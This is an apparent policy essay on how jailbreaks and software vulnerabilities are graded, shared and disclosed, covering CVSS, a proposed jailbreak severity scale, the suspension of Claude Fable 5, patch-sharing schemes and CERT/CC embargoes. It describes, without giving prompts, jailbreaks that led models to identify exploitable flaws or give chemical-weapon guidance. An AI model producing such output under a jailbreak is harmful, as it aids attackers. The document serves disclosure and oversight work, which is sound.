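People disagree about CVSS scores even when they have nothing to gain, so these figures don't prove that vendors understate severity. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Julia Wunder and colleagues (2024) surveyed 196 people who use the system and found that they rated common types of vulnerability inconsistently. In a follow-up, 59 participants scored the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% gave different severity ratings. Many of VulnCheck's 14,000 conflicts are therefore probably noise. Finding bias would require checking whether vendors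 score consistently lower than NIST, which a count of mismatches can't show. The noise also makes bias easier to hide, because a vendor that picks the lower of two defensible scores out of self-interest looks the same as one that picks it honestly.

### Developers grade their own jailbreaks

AI developers have even more freedom. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how developers handle reports from outsiders. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release.

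OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but the researchers who submit them can't see the rubric used to rate their severity. Rubrics also differ between companies, so a finding that one company rates as most severe might barely concern another. FAR.AI has better access than most outsiders, yet developers still contest its severity judgments, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't promise to act on a finding. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

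Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to understate severity. Companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside attackers, so confirming a universal jailbreak is embarrassing. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a written record of a severe flaw could also help someone who later sues for negligence.

Much of this evidence is first-hand testimony from two people who want developers to rely more on outside testers, and Gleave runs an organisation that does such testing. Their article includes no count like VulnCheck's. To make one for jailbreaks, a researcher would need two independent scores for each jailbreak, and often the only score is the developer's. The testimony is still good evidence that outsiders can't check the grades, because that depends only on whether the rubrics are public.

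Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability disclosure programmes. Google says that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and asks people to report them through the product instead. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they found a thumbs-down button with an "Offensive/Unsafe" label but nowhere to describe the method, and they received no acknowledgement. They also dispute Google's claim that fixes require long-term work, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Even if Google is right, a flaw that takes a long time to fix should still be graded, and the delay, if anything, makes it more serious.

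A developer might argue that jailbreaks are unavoidable. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof helps a vendor that wants to refuse a CVE identifier, because it shows that such guardrails are imperfect, and CVE's rule 4.1.6 excludes most ways around an "inherently imperfect" defence. But the proof has no bearing on severity, because unavoidable jailbreaks can still differ in how much harm they cause.

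An honest grade may also have little effect inside the company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In June 2026 a jailbreak report led to the withdrawal of two of the world's most capable models for nearly three weeks. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

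According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The US government learned of the researchers' report, and on 12 June it imposed export controls barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a second model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

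Anthropic complied but disagreed about the severity. It called the finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. It then tried the same tasks on weaker models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had unlocked only routine defensive work, which Fable 5's safeguards blocked as a precaution.

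If those results are right, they are strong evidence that the jailbreak gave attackers very little. They don't completely settle the dispute, because Anthropic measured only what the method had produced so far. A security official might reasonably worry about what else the method could produce from a model that had been on sale for three days.

Nobody was well placed to decide between the two views. Amazon had found the jailbreak, but it is a major investor in Anthropic and also sells its own models. Anthropic had two products off the market. The Commerce Department had imposed the controls, and it also houses the government's main AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI tested Fable 5's original and improved safeguards and, Anthropic reports, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That is useful evidence because CAISI had no obvious reason to flatter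 the company, but it concerns the safeguards as a whole and doesn't establish how severe the jailbreak was.

The two sides settled the matter by negotiation, without agreeing on how severe the jailbreak had been. Anthropic trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

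### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for such cases, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, so it doesn't apply to one that helps someone make a nerve agent.

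An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Gives expert-level output or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
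| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

If capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. Otherwise the assessor adds up the four scores and uses the total to set a provisional level. The assessor may raise this level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single very dangerous output, the lack of a quick fix, and a combination with other known flaws that increases the overall risk.

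Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a hole in a Java logging library that put a huge number of systems at risk. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a serious rating. If a jailbroken model finds the same hole today, the rating is CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell and the attacker gains nothing from the model's help.

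Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is a sensible way to judge how much it helps an attacker, but it makes the rating depend on other companies' products. If a rival releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, many jailbreaks of Fable 5 become CJS-0, even though Fable 5's own safeguards are no better. A registry that records CJS levels would therefore also need to record the date and the tools used for comparison.

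Assessors can also strongly influence a score by choosing which models to compare against. Based on Anthropic's tests, the Amazon jailbreak would probably have scored at or near zero for capability gain, and possibly CJS-0 overall. That result may well be right, but it also suited Anthropic, which was leading the work on the scale and chose the comparison models itself.

The rule against lowering a score is a good safeguard against a company playing down a bad result, but it works only if someone has first scored the four axes honestly. A developer that wanted a low level could give low scores from the start. Discoverability also creates an awkward incentive, because a jailbreak's rating rises if a researcher publishes it instead of keeping it secret.

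On 10 November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system covering capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. The proposal probably grew out of the July draft of the scale, because these criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes, and Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all belong to the Forum. Whether any developer has formally adopted either the draft or the proposal is unconfirmed.

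### Who should keep the scale?

CVSS also began with help from staff at companies whose products it rates, such as Cisco, Microsoft and Symantec. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council, a group of mostly business leaders who advised the US president, released the first version in 2005 and soon handed it to FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. Early users found serious problems, and FIRST published a second version in 2007, a third in 2015 and a fourth in 2023.

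Vendors still help to maintain CVSS, so vendor involvement alone doesn't make a scale untrustworthy. But FIRST's members also include teams from governments, universities and banks, which have to defend systems and would suffer if scores were too low. The Frontier Model Forum has no such members. If the Forum keeps the jailbreak scale, only companies whose models can receive a bad rating will have a formal say over it.

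Another advantage of CVSS is that anyone can check a score, because analysts are supposed to publish the answers behind it in a short string called a vector. This helped outsiders spot a problem with Oracle's scores under version 2. Oracle had invented a rating called "Partial+" for attacks that compromised, say, a whole database but not the operating system beneath it. The formula counted this as plain "Partial", so a remote attack that needed no password could score 7.5, when a rating of "Complete" would have made it 10. Security researchers objected, and they could be precise because Oracle's ratings were public.

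An outside body can still produce a bad score. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, let strangers read passwords and private keys from servers' memory. NIST gave it 5.0 out of 10, because version 2 of CVSS treated the leak as only a partial loss of confidentiality. Anthropic's scale handles such cases better in principle, because an assessor can raise a level that is obviously too low.

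Outsiders do not always rate flaws as more severe than developers do. The CERT Coordination Center rated the two universal jailbreaks it published in April 2025 as "low severity on their own". A developer with a fair case might therefore persuade an independent judge.

Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies it rates will lack credibility and should move to a body with broader membership. It prefers the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), a project of the software security non-profit OWASP, which had reached version 0.8. The author has a stake in the argument as a founding member of AIVSS. The other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but also from NIST, CISA and MITRE, which makes the mix much closer to FIRST's.

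Resilient Cyber also warns against using any severity score to decide what to fix first. For years before CISA's order in June, the US government based its patching deadlines on CVSS, although research had found that choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. A jailbreak scale could go wrong in the same way, since the same method is a nuisance in a customer service chatbot and a serious danger in an AI agent that controls a company's servers. A developer grading the method can't account for this difference, because only the customer knows what the agent can reach.

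Having too many scales would also cause problems. 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI, already has a public formula. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a weight of 25% to the share of tested vendors affected, 15% to the share of tested models affected, 30% to the method's flexibility across subjects, and 30% to the danger of its output. Under this formula, a jailbreak that works on every model and every subject but produces nothing dangerous scores 7 out of 10, while on Anthropic's scale it would be CJS-0. A reader who saw only "7" and "0" would assume that one of the assessors had made a mistake, although the two scales measure different things.

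A single severity scale wouldn't remove the conflict of interest if developers kept grading themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to set up their own standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. Such a body could agree on one scale quickly, but its founders would be among the companies with the most to gain from low severity grades.

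Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a modest remedy that could work with any scale. Developers would publish their rubrics in enough detail for an expert to apply them, and a researcher who disagreed with a grade could ideally appeal to an independent expert. A company could still overrule the expert, but its leaders would have to sign off on the decision, and it would appear in published statistics. In the Fable 5 dispute, such an expert could have repeated Anthropic's comparison with weaker models and then tried Amazon's method on harder targets. That would have given the government a second opinion from someone who was neither selling nor restricting the model.

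## Who may read the records and on what terms

An independent severity grade helps only the people who can see it. Several schemes launched in 2026 fall between open registries and members-only exchanges. Most of their fixes eventually reach the public, but members or customers may get them first.

### From open download to members only

Operators control access in five main ways:

- *Open bulk download.* Anyone can copy the whole database without an account.
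- *Free but licensed.* Anyone can copy the records, but must follow conditions such as crediting the source.
- *Registration.* Reading is free but requires an account, so the operator knows who its readers are and can exclude them. VulnCheck's list of exploited vulnerabilities works this way.
- *Subscription.* Anyone who pays can read the records.
- *Members only.* An organisation has to qualify for membership, and often has to pay or contribute as well.

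A database can combine several of these. The CVE List, for example, offers a bulk download under a licence.

| Database | Price | Licence and redistribution | Machine access |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE List | Free | MITRE's terms allow copying, adapting and redistribution with its copyright notice | Bulk download |
| AVID | Free | "Open-source", but its mission statement names no licence | Data files on GitHub |
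| GitHub Advisory Database | Free | Creative Commons licence allows any reuse with credit | Bulk download and query service |
| OSV | Free | Each record keeps the licence of its original source | Bulk download and query service |
| VulnDB (commercial) | Subscription, price on request | Contract normally restricts redistribution | Query service for customers |

The licence can matter more than the price. CVE's founders rejected X-Force over copyright, and a company that builds a scanner today faces the same problem. It can include CVE records in its product if it keeps MITRE's notice. It can also buy VulnDB, which the security company Flashpoint promotes for its coverage of flaws without CVE identifiers, but would normally need a further agreement to pass those records on to its customers. AVID's maintainers call the AI Vulnerability Database an open-source knowledge base, but that description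 is not a licence, so a company should ask before reselling its records.

OSV, which Google runs, collects records from many sources and converts them to one format. Software can fetch any of them from a public address without logging in. But a person may not learn much from them. OSV's *CGA-2w9c-phq9-xm8h* (2026), for instance, lists the affected packages and the version that fixes each one, which is enough for a scanner, but it has no summary or other explanation of the flaw.

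### A model of selling early warnings

In the early 2000s, companies such as iDefense began paying people to report flaws and selling the warnings to subscribers. The CERT Coordination Center took reports without paying for them and warned everyone for free. Kannan and Telang (2005), in *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, asked which arrangement was better for software users.

In the model, a program has one flaw, and a well-meaning researcher and a criminal both look for it. Each can improve the odds of finding it first by working harder, which costs money. If the criminal wins, every user suffers an attack. If the researcher wins, an intermediary learns of the flaw and warns its users in time to protect themselves. Most users would lose little in an attack and a few would lose a lot.

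The intermediary can be a private seller or a public body. The seller sets the researcher's reward and the subscription fee, and a user subscribes if the fee is lower than the loss it expects to avoid. The public body pays no reward, charges no fee and warns everyone.

A seller can make its warnings more valuable by leaking the flaw after its subscribers are safe. Suppose a hospital would lose $1 million in an attack. There is a 50% chance that a researcher finds the flaw before a criminal does, and a 10% chance that the researcher finds it first but the criminal later finds it too. If the seller keeps the flaw secret, a subscription saves the hospital 10% of $1 million, or $100,000, on average. If the seller always leaks, criminals can use every flaw the researcher reports against non-subscribers, so the subscription is worth 50% of $1 million, or $500,000.

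Kannan and Telang draw some of their graphs for users whose losses range from 0 to 100, with an average of 33. With the values behind those graphs, and assuming that nobody finds the flaw without making an effort, their formulas give these results:

| Intermediary | Chance that the criminal finds the flaw first | Users the intermediary warns early | Average cost per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public body that pays no rewards | 42% | All, but it receives no reports | 13.9 |
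| Seller that leaks | 22% | One third | 19.0 |
| Seller that doesn't leak | 37% | One third | 12.9 |
| Public body that pays rewards | 25% | All | 8.4, plus 2.4 in public money |

The seller that leaks cuts the criminal's chance of success roughly in half, because its reward makes the researcher work harder and discourages the criminal. Users are still worse off than with a public body that does nothing. Their loss of 19.0 consists of 7.2 from attacks by a criminal who finds the flaw first, 4.7 from attacks on non-subscribers after a leak, and 7.1 in subscription fees. The most profitable fee in this model prices out two thirds of users, whatever the reward.

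A seller that doesn't leak does slightly better than the unpaid public body, but only when people rarely find flaws by chance. With the values used here, the public body becomes the better choice once the researcher and the criminal each have more than about a 12% chance of finding the flaw without trying. At 20%, users lose 17.3 on average with the public body and 18.1 with the seller. Kannan and Telang conclude that a seller free to leak is almost always worse than having no market, and that the best arrangement is a public body that pays researchers and warns everyone.

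These results depend on there being only one seller, whose subscribers don't pass its warnings on. Kannan and Telang also assume that a leak helps only attackers, because other users would take too long to find the information. They further assume that anyone who gets a warning in time is safe, and that the public body can warn users without helping criminals. They left it to later research to test the model against real data.

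### What changes when the flaw is a jailbreak

The assumptions fit a bug in a model-serving library fairly well, because a company that hears about it can install a patch or block the malformed requests. They don't fit a jailbreak of a hosted model, because only the developer can change the model, although a hospital that learns of the jailbreak can switch off a feature or add its own filter.

As in the six-firm example, outsiders bear much of the harm. The victims of phishing messages written with a jailbroken model would never have bought a subscription, so a seller's income would reflect only a small part of the harm its warnings could prevent.

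In the model, a free public body does well because its warnings help users and not attackers. The biggest difference with jailbreaks is that attackers can use a published one at once. Until the developer blocks it, a public body that publishes the prompt does the same damage as a seller that leaks it. The argument for free public warnings still holds if the body announces that the jailbreak exists and which AI systems it affects, but keeps the method secret.

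The incentive to leak is also weaker in an exchange between AI developers. The Frontier Model Forum sells no subscriptions, and a leak would expose its members' own models, so the Forum is more likely to publish too little than to leak. Kannan and Telang's warning applies better to companies that sell protection.

In the model, a free public body does better relative to a seller as unpaid discoveries become more common. This favours a free registry even more for jailbreaks than for ordinary bugs, because many people look for jailbreaks out of curiosity or for professional reasons, and some report them without any prospect of payment, as Rich Barton-Cooper did with xAI.

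Ordinary software flaws have become a little more like jailbreaks. Akrites' *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, an open letter from June 2026, warns that attackers can use AI to work out a flaw from its published patch and quickly build an attack. If that is right, even publishing a fix puts users who are slow to install it at risk, so organisations have a reason to want fixes before everyone else.

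### Four schemes for open-source software

Four schemes announced in May and June 2026 prepare fixes for open-source software, and at least one gives its members a head start of a set length. The schemes mainly cover ordinary software flaws, many of them found with AI. They could cover a bug in an open-source library that serves language models, but not a jailbreak of ChatGPT or Claude.

| Scheme | Who pays | Who gets what first | What reaches the public |
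|---|---|---|---|
| Lightwell (IBM and Red Hat) | IBM and Red Hat, presumably; customer prices unconfirmed | Aimed at Red Hat's business customers; any head start is unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Athena (Chainguard) | Chainguard and its customers, presumably; no published prices | Members get fixed versions 30 days before disclosure | Fixes or patch files from disclosure day |
| Akrites (Linux Foundation) | Members, through fees and loaned engineers, plus seed funding | The response team sees the flaws; operators of critical infrastructure may get early help | Fixes in the original projects |
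| OSERA (FINOS) | Member institutions | Members get tested, ready-built releases | Patched source code |

Lightwell is backed by $5 billion and focuses on the open-source software that businesses use. Máirín Duffy, an engineer at Red Hat, told Poireault that Lightwell was for Red Hat's customers "where open-source package versions are at risk today". Many businesses run old versions that volunteers no longer maintain, and might pay for fixes. Red Hat also belongs to Akrites, through which some of the same fixes could reach everyone.

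Athena began partly because banks were finding vulnerabilities they weren't equipped to fix. Quincy Castro, the security chief of Chainguard, which sells hardened open-source software, told Poireault that this was happening at banks with access to frontier models. Athena's members include BNY, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley. Help Net Security's *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches* (2026) reports that the coalition's patches covered 500 projects by mid-June.

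Suppose a bank's AI tool found the memory bug from the earlier example, and the bank reported it to Athena. Under the process in Chainguard's *The industry coalition to protect open source software from AI attacks*, Chainguard would check for duplicates, trace when the bug entered the code and build a fixed version. Members could install that version 30 days before the bug became public. Chainguard's other library customers would get the fix on disclosure day. If the bug affected the library's latest version, Akrites would pass the fix to the library's maintainers. If it affected only older versions, Chainguard would give everyone the patch files on disclosure day.

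A start-up that used the library but belonged to no scheme would therefore have to wait 30 days longer than the bank. It might still have some protection in the meantime, because Athena sends details to companies that run networks or sell security products so that they can block attacks before the flaw is public. According to Chainguard's *Expanding Athena*, these partners see more than the anonymised summaries that members receive. Each partner must describe the software it cares about, the attacks it can stop and the time it needs. A person at Chainguard reviews that description, and a filter then sends the partner only the flaws that match it.

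Athena also publishes OSV records for flaws that will probably never get a CVE identifier because they are no longer in the latest version of the software. Without these records, users of older versions would have little chance of learning that they were exposed. The records benefit the public directly, even though Chainguard's partners can get them faster.

Akrites focuses more on returning fixes to the original projects. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched it with 19 listed backers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Citi and JPMorganChase. Each member lends one to ten engineers and pays for one of three membership tiers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*. Alpha-Omega, a fund within the Linux Foundation, provides the seed money.

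Francis Perron, who directs Akrites' response team, told other security specialists in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* (2026) that the team will normally check a finding, remove duplicates and prepare a patch before disclosing anything. It will also try to involve a project's maintainers early. Because members supply the engineers, some of their employees presumably see flaws before the public does. Akrites has promised to help operators of critical infrastructure install patches before attackers can target them, but its launch announcement doesn't specify which operators qualify or how early they would get help. It planned to begin accepting automated reports in September and to let anyone use its finished software, but neither step has been confirmed.

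The Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance (OSERA) comes from FINOS, the Linux Foundation's group for financial companies. It mostly repairs known flaws in old software that banks still use, so secrecy matters less. In a pilot with five banks, it patched four Java frameworks and first released the patched versions in a members-only store, according to the Linux Foundation's *FINOS Announces Intent to Form OSERA* (2026).

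The source code of every version that OSERA maintains is now public. FINOS's *Secure open source. In production. At scale* sets the General membership fee at $15,000 to $90,000 per year or other membership period, depending on the firm's size, while Premier members also govern the scheme and choose its priorities. A small company that pays nothing can build the patched software itself, but it doesn't get the ready-built releases or the evidence a bank might need to satisfy a regulator.

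### Control over unfixed flaws

These schemes put many unfixed flaws in a few hands. Chainguard alone counts 21,175 validated "zero days", or flaws without a public fix, in Athena's total. An attacker who stole even a small part of such a collection would have a large advantage. Akrites argues that every extra organisation holding an unpatched flaw makes a leak more likely. This supports sharing with fewer organisations, but a leak from one of them could then do more damage.

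Customers may also come to depend on one supplier. The Linux Foundation warned when it announced OSERA that separate efforts, including commercial clearinghouses, could lead to fragmentation, new lock-ins and "systemic concentration risks". OSERA is an alternative to those efforts, so its backers have an interest in saying this. But a bank that has moved hundreds of applications to one company's patched libraries would find it expensive to leave, even if the price rose sharply.

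Chainguard replies that it hands the last stage to Akrites because a fix for the whole ecosystem can't belong to a single vendor. That is a good answer to worries about who controls the final fix, but it doesn't change who knows about the flaw in the preceding weeks or who can buy early protection. There is no sign that Chainguard leaks flaws, and getting caught would badly damage a security company. Under Kannan and Telang's model, there is still a conflict of interest, because a company that sells early fixes earns more when other users feel exposed.

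Some open-source developers worry about Akrites itself. Eli Schwartz had heard that it would declare itself "maintainer of last resort" and publish its own version if a project was too slow to fix a flaw. Wheeler (2026), in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, replied that fixes go back to the original project. The launch announcement limits the last-resort role to critical packages without an active maintainer. That should reassure most projects, but someone still has to decide whether a volunteer maintainer who responds only about once a month counts as active.

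Secrecy may also give defenders less time than the schemes rely on. Jonathan Corbet, a long-time Linux journalist and developer, doubts that a flaw is secret if language models can find it, and thinks embargoes may only delay fixes. Akrites' early experience gives his doubt some support. Its technical head, Christopher Robinson, estimated that about 30% of the thousands of reports it had received were duplicates, so different people were often finding the same flaws. Attackers with similar tools could find them too. But most of the reports weren't duplicates, and keeping those flaws secret until a patch is ready may still protect users.

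### Who a members-only record leaves out

For jailbreaks, the closest equivalent to these schemes is the Frontier Model Forum's exchange, which is open only to the Forum's six members. At least four other groups have good reason to read its records, though they don't all need the same information. These are smaller developers, organisations that deploy models, academics and foreign governments.

A redacted record would give a hospital or a bank most of what it needs. For the invented universal jailbreak, it could name the developer and model, give the dates when the jailbreak worked, describe the kinds of harmful output, and state the severity and whether a fix exists. It would leave out the prompt and technique. The hospital can't retrain the model, so it loses little by not seeing the prompt, and it could still decide whether to switch off a risky feature. The CERT Coordination Center's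 2025 record of two jailbreaks already included much of this.

Smaller developers need more than a redacted record, which would warn them to look for a similar weakness but leave them to find the jailbreak again before they could test their own models. If the six largest developers had fixed the jailbreak, attackers might turn to models whose makers had never heard of it. One solution would be to follow Athena's arrangement with its security partners. A developer outside the exchange could describe its models, its test procedures and how it would protect the information, and after a review receive only the jailbreaks likely to work on its models. If a model's weights are public, the exchange could also test it on the exchange's own computers and tell the developer only how often the safeguards failed. Keeping the jailbreaks secret would be harder with a hosted model, because the developer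 would see every prompt in its logs.

Academics would benefit most from aggregate statistics. In July, for example, Chainguard reported that 42% of the flaws submitted to Athena by then were of high or critical severity, that attackers could reach 86% over a network, and that about 7% were in packages more than five years old. None of these figures would help anyone attack a particular system. An exchange for jailbreaks could similarly publish the share that worked on several companies' models, the most common kinds of harmful output, and the share that worked again after a fix. Researchers could then study whether safeguards were improving, but they would need a sample of the full records to check how the exchange had classified each jailbreak. The exchange could perhaps share that sample after the developers had fixed the flaws, under an agreement not to publish the prompts.

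Part of the problem for foreign governments is that they depend on American companies, which own all six members and whose models are used in hospitals, schools and ministries around the world. A health ministry in Kenya or France would learn of a serious flaw from a public redacted record at the same time as its counterpart in Washington, but its experts couldn't use that record to test the jailbreak themselves. An exchange might reasonably hesitate to give them the prompt, since some governments would want to use it for more than testing.

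Redaction also has drawbacks. Attackers can learn from even a short entry that a working method exists, which may encourage them to look for it. Redaction also lets whoever edits the record hide embarrassing facts along with dangerous ones. If the developer does the editing, it can describe a jailbreak that produced instructions for a nerve agent as "unsafe chemistry content", and no outsider will know how serious the failure was. An editor with no stake in the model, such as the CERT Coordination Center, could remove the prompt and leave the rest.

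## When a flaw is disclosed and to whom

Someone has to decide when to publish a record, even a redacted one. For ordinary software flaws, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) normally publishes 45 days after it receives a report, whether or not a fix exists. AI developers' bounty programs for the most dangerous jailbreaks have no such deadline. A researcher who joins such a program may have to keep a jailbreak secret even after the developer has blocked it.

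### How CERT/CC runs an embargo

Coordinated disclosure means telling the affected vendors first and the public later. It starts when a researcher reports a flaw to CERT/CC, which checks the report and decides whether to help. CERT/CC tells researchers that it sometimes declines valid reports because the flaw is minor or its staff lack the time. If it accepts a report, it sends the vendor the details, along with the researcher's name unless the researcher objects to being named.

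The embargo then begins and, under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, lasts until 45 days after the initial report. CERT/CC's guidance for reporters counts the 45 days from the first attempt to contact the vendor, but the difference is small if staff make contact quickly. During the embargo, CERT/CC may tell anyone it trusts who can help with a solution. These people often include vendors whose products turn out to be safe, outside experts, critical infrastructure operators that seem to be at risk, and CERT/CC's sponsors. CISA is a sponsor, so the US government can learn of a flaw weeks before the public does.

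CERT/CC sends the vendor and the researcher a draft one or two weeks before publication. The vendor may dispute the draft, and CERT/CC prints vendors' statements word for word beside its own account, as it did with DeepSeek's reply in the record of the two jailbreaks. The vendor can also ask for more time, but it cannot block publication. If the vendor doesn't respond, CERT/CC sends a reminder, tries to warn other companies that build on the product, and publishes anyway.

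CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw or the threat is especially serious. It may wait longer if the fix requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. It may also decide not to publish. Researchers who disagree with its timing can publish their own findings whenever they like.

CERT/CC calls 45 days "a pretty tough deadline for a large organization" and doubts that a shorter one would help. It rejects waiting indefinitely for a fix because, in its experience, people who find flaws then feel they have to publish them to force the vendor to act.

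A single publication date can leave vendors that are notified late with little time to respond. CERT/CC published the two jailbreaks in April 2025, 50 days after it notified the first five companies. Meta had 38 days' notice and X had 17. Giving X a full 45 days would have left the customers of all the other companies uninformed until late May.

### Does publication make vendors faster?

A software vendor doesn't bear all the losses that a flaw causes its users, so it has less reason to patch quickly than they would like. In a 2008 model by the economists Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, a vendor left to itself typically patches later than would be best for society. In the model, a coordinator can correct this by shortening the period before the flaw is published.

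Arora and Telang tested the effect of publication in a 2010 study with Ramayya Krishnan and Yubao Yang, using records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus. Allowing for differences such as the flaw's severity, they estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, a vendor with a 2% chance of releasing its patch on any day before publication would have almost a 5% chance afterwards, and the average wait would fall from 50 days to a little over 20.

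This result describes what vendors do once a flaw is public, so it is only indirect evidence about the effect of threatening to publish. The study also found that vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed. CERT/CC's deadlines may explain the difference, but CERT/CC also chooses its cases and may pick ones that vendors would have fixed quickly anyway.

Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyzes the study's shared data and gives reason for caution. In the raw data for 2001 to 2003, vendors took longer to patch public flaws than privately reported ones. The blog suggests that researchers tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors fixed those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, it concludes that private disclosure made patches 35% slower on average, or 63% slower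 in a later version of the model, but it warns that the fit is very poor.

The published figures appear to show the opposite. The blog uses a Cox model, in which a positive coefficient means the event, here a patch, tends to come sooner. The blog's averaging gives private disclosure a positive effect, which would mean faster patches. Read this way, the same output also shows vendors fixing severe flaws and open-source software sooner, as the 2010 study found. The reanalysis therefore doesn't confirm that publication speeds up patching, and it shows how much the answer depends on which flaws researchers choose to report privately.

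Vendors may also patch faster when other vendors share the flaw. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) found that a vendor's patching time depended both on direct rivals with the same flaw and on vendors in other markets that had it. One plausible reason is that the first patch reveals the flaw to everyone, including attackers, and leaves the slower vendors' customers exposed.

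That pressure is much weaker for jailbreaks. When a developer blocks a jailbreak of a hosted model, it changes its own servers and releases no patch for outsiders to study, so a rival with the same weakness learns nothing unless someone tells it.

Publication could still push AI developers to act, because customers and governments would notice. When export controls kept Fable 5 off the market, Anthropic had a new classifier ready within three weeks, which suggests that a developer can move fast when delay is expensive. But nobody has yet measured whether publication shortens the time a developer takes to block a jailbreak, and too few cases have been published to measure it.

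### What researchers may say about a jailbreak

Anthropic runs several reporting channels with very different terms. One of them, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. As of May 2026, they could say publicly that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they needed Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones". The published terms give no end date for this restriction. Anthropic may use, share or publish submissions indefinitely.

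Anthropic's bounty for ordinary software flaws gives researchers more freedom to disclose. In the version of the policy dated 7 May 2026, Anthropic supports their right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation. It also promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. Jailbreaks are out of scope, though the policy gives an email address for reporting them.

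Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, launched after the model's return, comes closest to CERT/CC's practice. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone may submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected developers. The programme doesn't pay for submissions. One weakness compared with CERT/CC's process is that the company with the flaw helps decide when the public hears about it.

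| Channel | What it accepts | What the researcher may publish | May the researcher tell other developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Nothing about the jailbreak without consent | Apparently not without consent |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreak programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | The finding, once both sides agree the timing | Yes |
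| Anthropic, ordinary bug bounty | Software and infrastructure flaws, not jailbreaks | The finding, after written confirmation | Yes, about similar flaws in their services |
| OpenAI, biological bounty | Jailbreaks on biological threats | Nothing: the agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and messages | Unclear |

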